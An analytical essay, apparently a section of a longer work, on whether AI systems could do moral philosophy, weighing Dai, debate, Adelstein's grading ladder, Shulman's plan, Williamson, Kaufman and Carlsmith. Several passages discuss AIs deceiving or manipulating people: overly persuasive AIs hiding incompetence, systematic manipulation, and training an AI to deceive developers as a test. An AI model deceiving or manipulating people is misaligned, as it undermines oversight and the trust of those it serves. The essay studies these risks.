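Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics. Dai, a computer engineer best known for work on cryptography, compares mathematics to NP, a class of problems whose answers are easy to check once found. A yes-or-no question is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

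For example, finding out whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 38, 41, 57 and 62 add up to 117 may mean trying all 64 possible selections, and a list of 100 numbers has more than 10³⁰. But anyone can quickly check that 14 + 41 + 62 = 117. Finding out whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is similar, because a proof checker can quickly confirm a proof that somebody supplies.

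Dai allows that a mathematical dispute may take a couple more rounds to find and repair flaws in a proof. In philosophy, people offer arguments, objections, replies, and replies to the replies, and he suggests there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle every question.

The contrast is a little too sharp. Set theorists still argue about the Continuum Hypothesis, which the standard axioms cannot settle. And some moral arguments are hard to find but easy to check. Parfit's argument about the worlds A, A+ and B took ingenuity to invent, but a reader can follow it in a few minutes. People may never agree, though, on whether to accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises.

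Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints an answer and stops. Schmidhuber's version can change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, even if it never stops running.

For example, Clarke-Doane's computer, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms, could print "consistent" at the start and change that answer only if it found a proof. Its final answer would certainly be right, but nobody watching could be sure that "consistent" was final. Dai thinks philosophers are in much the same position, since they never know when they have arrived at a correct answer.

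The comparison may make philosophy seem more reliable than it is, because nobody has shown that philosophers would settle on fixed views if they argued for long enough, or that those views would be correct.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

1. Proposing new ideas, arguments and objections.
2. Evaluating ideas and arguments that people have already proposed.
3. Changing how one proposes and evaluates arguments, in response to past ones.

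Suppose someone hears about a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. She judges that the case refutes the principle of always saving the greater number. She may also become warier of any principle that counts only results, and start inventing similar cases herself. A model trained on her verdicts would learn how she evaluates arguments, but not these other responses.

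Developers could still use that model to search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai thinks this might work, but sees no way to be confident that it would not end in disaster. Models can learn from only a few examples of people thinking up new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's thinking changes.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI philosophy with AI-generated images of hands, which often had six fingers at the time. He expected developers to fix the hands eventually, because anyone can spot a bad one and photographers can supply more good examples. Image generators have since become much better at hands. Philosophy has the same shortage of good examples, but nobody can quickly produce more or easily tell whether a model is improving.

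A critic commenting on the essay asked why models would not learn philosophy from the existing literature and from people's ratings. The critic added that people would not willingly give power to AIs they knew to be incompetent. Dai answered that AIs might become so persuasive that people could not defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. People might then not know that the AIs were incompetent.

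### Two AIs and a judge

If an answer is too hard for a person to check directly, a second AI can look for its flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to do this through a game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge awards the win to the one that gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know everything about either place, because each AI has a reason to mention whatever would defeat the other. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than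 refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a judge that is a program running in polynomial time. On its own, the judge can decide only problems in P. If one AI supplies evidence, it can decide problems in NP. If a second AI can respond, it can decide whether there is a statement that no reply defeats, and each further exchange lets it decide questions about a longer sequence of statements and replies. With enough exchanges and perfect play on both sides, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the program takes.

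Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000, but suppose Alice says there are 78,499.

1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 41,538 primes below 500,000, which is right, and 36,961 above, which is one too many.
2. Bob points to the upper half as the false one.
3. Alice divides her total for that half in the same way, Bob again picks the part with a false total, and they continue.
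4. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and Alice loses.

If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false claim to point to. The judge can tell whether Alice counted the primes correctly by checking only some additions and testing one number.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Perfect play might also need far more computing power than any AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes versions of debate in which the AI arguing for the right answer has the advantage even with limited computing time.

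The theorem assumes that the judge is right about the last step. Everyone can agree on whether a particular number is prime, but suppose the question is whether eating meat is wrong. Bob says it is, because farming causes animals pain. Alice replies that an animal's pain matters much less than a person's, and Bob answers that pain matters equally whoever feels it. If the debate comes down to that claim, the winner depends on whether the judge accepts it, even though neither AI has lied. Perfect play shows what follows from the judge's premises, but the theorem gives no reason to think those premises are true.

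*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this dependence. In its model, the right answer to a question is the one an AI can defend before a particular judge against every objection. The right answer can therefore differ between judges with different premises.

Lechner and colleagues also study what happens when some verdicts differ from the true judge's. They describe learning problems in which AIs can make d mistakes or fewer if every verdict is correct, but in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. This result still assumes that there is a true judge, and in ethics people disagree about who that would be.

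Debate does not always make a judge more accurate, even when researchers know the answers. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions but could not measure the judge's accuracy.

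### Could AI become good at philosophy?

Matthew Adelstein, under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. He estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs will probably get closer to those answers than people do, even if they never reach them.

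One of his reasons is that people already know things they cannot verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they have moved too far away for us ever to see them again. He thinks whatever allows people to know such things could probably work for AIs too. But we believe in those stars because well-tested theories of physics imply they are still there. If Harman is right that moral claims play no part in explaining what we observe, no tested theory supports moral principles in this way.

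Adelstein suggests that AIs might become good at philosophy by default. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, and they used it to do philosophy even though they were not selected for answering philosophical questions. Superintelligent AIs might likewise acquire philosophical skill along with their other abilities. He admits that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that started with the wrong moral beliefs would keep them. Street would add that the fact that evolution produced philosophers is no evidence that their moral beliefs are true.

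His second proposal is that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, as it often seems to be. Many people can tell that Parfit was an outstanding philosopher, though few could write philosophy as good as his.

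The example also shows a weakness, because philosophers who admire Parfit's arguments often reject his conclusions. They can recognise quality without agreeing about what is true. Adelstein concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, graders could climb the ladder indefinitely without finding out whether the Kantian or the utilitarian is right.

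Mistakes could also build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a better successor, the chance of 20 good choices in a row would be 36%. A later generation might repair an earlier mistake, but not if it had inherited the same blind spot. In mathematics, Lean could catch a false proof at any stage, whatever the graders thought of it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

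Adelstein wants graders to ignore whether they agree with an AI's conclusions, unless a conclusion is so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception is reasonable for geography, but in ethics it could lead graders to mark down the discoveries they were hoping for. A grader who finds it absurd that fish matter morally would treat an AI's conclusion that they do as evidence of bad reasoning.

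### Choosing a method by its record

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would find out which rules give the best answers to questions they can check, in subjects such as mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then trust an AI that follows those rules on questions they cannot check.

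In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman said the set of rules should be as small and simple as possible, so that nobody could write their favourite answers into it. One possible rule is to ask what you would think if the evidence favoured the other political side. Another is to record a hypothesis before running an experiment.

He also proposed tests for the rules. Developers could train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, and look for rules that made deception impossible. They could also give an AI only the information available in 1900 and see whether it anticipated quantum mechanics.

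Shulman expects this to help with moral questions partly because they often involve claims about facts and logic. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. Some opponents of letting women into a profession argued that women did not want to enter it, but if that were true, the ban would have been pointless. An AI that reasoned well could expose the flaws in such arguments, and people could follow its explanation. It would be less help to people who agreed about all the facts but still disagreed about what was right.

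Adelstein himself raises the main objection, that the best methods for questions we can check may not be the best for questions we cannot. Suppose one AI prefers simple laws to intuitions about particular cases, and another does the opposite. The first will probably do better at physics, where people's intuitions about falling objects are often wrong. In ethics it might favour maximising happiness, one of the simplest moral theories, and tell the doctor to cut up the healthy man. We could not tell from its success in physics whether it had overcome a human prejudice or applied a rule that works in physics but not in ethics.

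Questions with checkable answers might also fail to distinguish between two AIs that disagree about morality. Both could answer every question in mathematics and science correctly, while one counted an animal's pain equally with a person's and the other gave it a hundredth of the weight.

Disagreement among set theorists is some evidence for the objection. Woodin, Hamkins, and Asperó and Schindler can check each other's proofs, but their skill with proofs has not led them to agree about the Continuum Hypothesis, whose truth they cannot check.

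Adelstein replies that if this plan does not produce good AI philosophers, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure an AI had found the right answers. This may be a reason to prefer Shulman's plan to the alternatives, but it does not show that the plan would work.

### Is philosophy more like science or literature?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. In his view, philosophers seek knowledge by methods that are not fundamentally different from those of other sciences, and they make progress through many small contributions rather than occasional visionary leaps.

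*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if Williamson is right, AIs that can do the work of mathematicians and natural scientists should also be able to do philosophy by similar methods, with many copies working on small problems at once. However, the essay tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

Dai responded by asking why we understand philosophy so much less well if it is just another science. Logic and set theory give an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction does something similar for science. This mathematical rule predicts new data by considering every program that could have produced the old data, with more weight for shorter programs. Dai knows of nothing remotely like these for philosophy.

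A defender of Williamson could answer that formal accounts often come long after the arguments they describe, as they did for Euclid's proofs. But Euclid's readers could check his arguments and agree on the result before any formal account existed, which readers of moral philosophy seldom do.

Williamson's view may also give less reason for optimism about AI and ethics than it seems to. Set theorists still disagree about axioms, so an AI could be as good at ethics as it is at set theory without settling whether Kant or the utilitarians were right.

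In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Leiter Reports, the philosopher Dan Kaufman rejects the comparison with science altogether. He argues that people have disagreed about every significant philosophical question for millennia and will never assemble a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is much more like literature, in which it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses. He also doubts that software without feelings could help anyone understand value or obligation, because he thinks these presuppose human feelings.

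David Wallace, another philosopher, replied that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because questions leave the subject once people make progress on them. Whether matter is made of atoms, for example, used to be a philosophical question. That example offers limited encouragement for ethics, because scientists settled the question by finding ways to test it, and nobody has found a comparable test for moral principles. Wallace was also inclined to count the rejection of slavery as a permanent advance, but Kaufman warned that a moral consensus can quickly reverse.

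Another reader suggested giving AI the more modest job of working out what each philosophical view implies and which views are incompatible. People would still have to choose their own starting points. Proofs like Arrhenius's already do some of this work, and people can check them.

Kaufman's point about voice matters even if there are moral truths. Someone who gives up meat only because an AI told her to may be doing the right thing without understanding why it is right. Mathematicians who learn from millions of lines of code that a theorem is true similarly miss out on understanding why, but they can at least be sure that it is true.

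### Reasoning in a way that people would endorse

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do some kinds of philosophy, especially ethics. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes philosophy as a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people who agree about how to treat each other may be unsure whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith suspects that their moral practices could develop in more than one direction, with none uniquely correct. They may still care which direction an AI takes, because one of those directions is their own.

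He therefore wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He compares teaching this to bringing someone into a culture rather than to teaching them mathematics. He expects that very advanced AIs will know how people would reason, and thinks it will be harder to make them reason that way themselves.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI is unsure whether a certain way of giving advice would be manipulative. It could ask people, but it might be able to predict that their answer would change with how it phrased the question. It cannot choose a phrasing without already having a view about manipulation. Carlsmith thinks that AIs systematically manipulating people would be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent ruin.

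He does not think AIs must get all of philosophy right. People make philosophical mistakes constantly, and life goes on. It also takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone.

Dai replied that Carlsmith had not emphasized the difficulties enough. Having people write and grade philosophy is slow and expensive, and relying on their judgements may be unsafe when an AI is extremely good at finding arguments that people will approve of. An AI might also seem competent while lacking important parts of human reasoning.

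Dai added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers seem to have to either impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and he finds neither option acceptable.

If Carlsmith is right that there may be no correct method, disagreement does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. But developers would then find it harder to defend choosing one tradition over another, because they could not claim that theirs was closer to the truth. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different methods even after reflection, and he takes no strong stand on whose method an AI should use. The same problem can arise within one person if her conclusions depend on which arguments she hears first.

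### What would each method find?

If developers used each of these methods to find out whether eating meat is wrong, what they learned would depend on the nature of moral truth. In this table, "anti-realism" means Street's version, which holds that moral truths depend on people's own values.

| Method | If realism is true | If anti-realism is true | If pluralism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence by default | The truth, if intelligence brings true moral starting points with it | What follows from the values the AI acquired in training | Whether eating meat is wrong by each standard |
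| Debate | The truth, if the judge's moral premises are true | What the judge's values imply | Whether it is wrong by the judge's standard |
| The ladder | The truth, if better philosophers are closer to it | A more refined version of the first graders' values, or a gradual departure from them | A verdict by whichever standard the graders favour |
| Shulman's plan | The truth, if rules that work in science also work in ethics | The facts about farming, and what people's values imply about them | Whether it is wrong by each standard |
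| Human-like philosophy | The truth, if human reflection leads to it | What people would conclude on reflection | A verdict by the standard people would choose on reflection |

Every entry under realism is conditional, and nobody could test the conditions without already knowing some moral truths. A realist who trusts Shulman's plan, for example, has to believe that good reasoning about physics is also good reasoning about ethics. A realist who prefers Carlsmith's approach has to believe that human reflection tends towards the truth, which Street's evolutionary argument gives some reason to doubt.

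Adelstein points out that anti-realism could make an AI's task easier. If moral truths depend on what people would value after reflection, an AI could learn them by studying people, and its predictions would in principle be testable. This is a good point about a single person and a single way of reflecting, but it helps less when two people would reach different conclusions.

For such cases, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a compromise in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Suppose that after reflection 50% of people would be total utilitarians, 30% would care only about how things go for particular people, and 20% would think that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. The AI would then do what a parliament with those proportions would vote for.

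Anti-realism does not imply that anyone should adopt a parliament, even if it may be a fair way to share power. Someone with Caligula's values would have no reason of his own to accept the result, except perhaps fear of losing everything. The proposal depends on first accepting that people's views should have equal weight, which is itself a moral view. Other anti-realists think that nothing is right or wrong, so on their view none of these methods could discover a moral truth.

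If pluralism were true, people would have the most left to decide. An AI could correctly tell them that eating meat is wrong by a utilitarian standard and permissible by a Kantian one, but, like Clarke-Doane's doctor, they would still have to decide what to do.

Adelstein suggests trusting AIs on matters where different methods lead to the same answer. But most AIs will have learned from the same human writings, so their agreement would not be independent evidence, and an anti-realist would also expect them to agree. Agreement would be stronger evidence among AIs trained by people with very different values, especially if the AIs agreed on a conclusion that none of those people had wanted.
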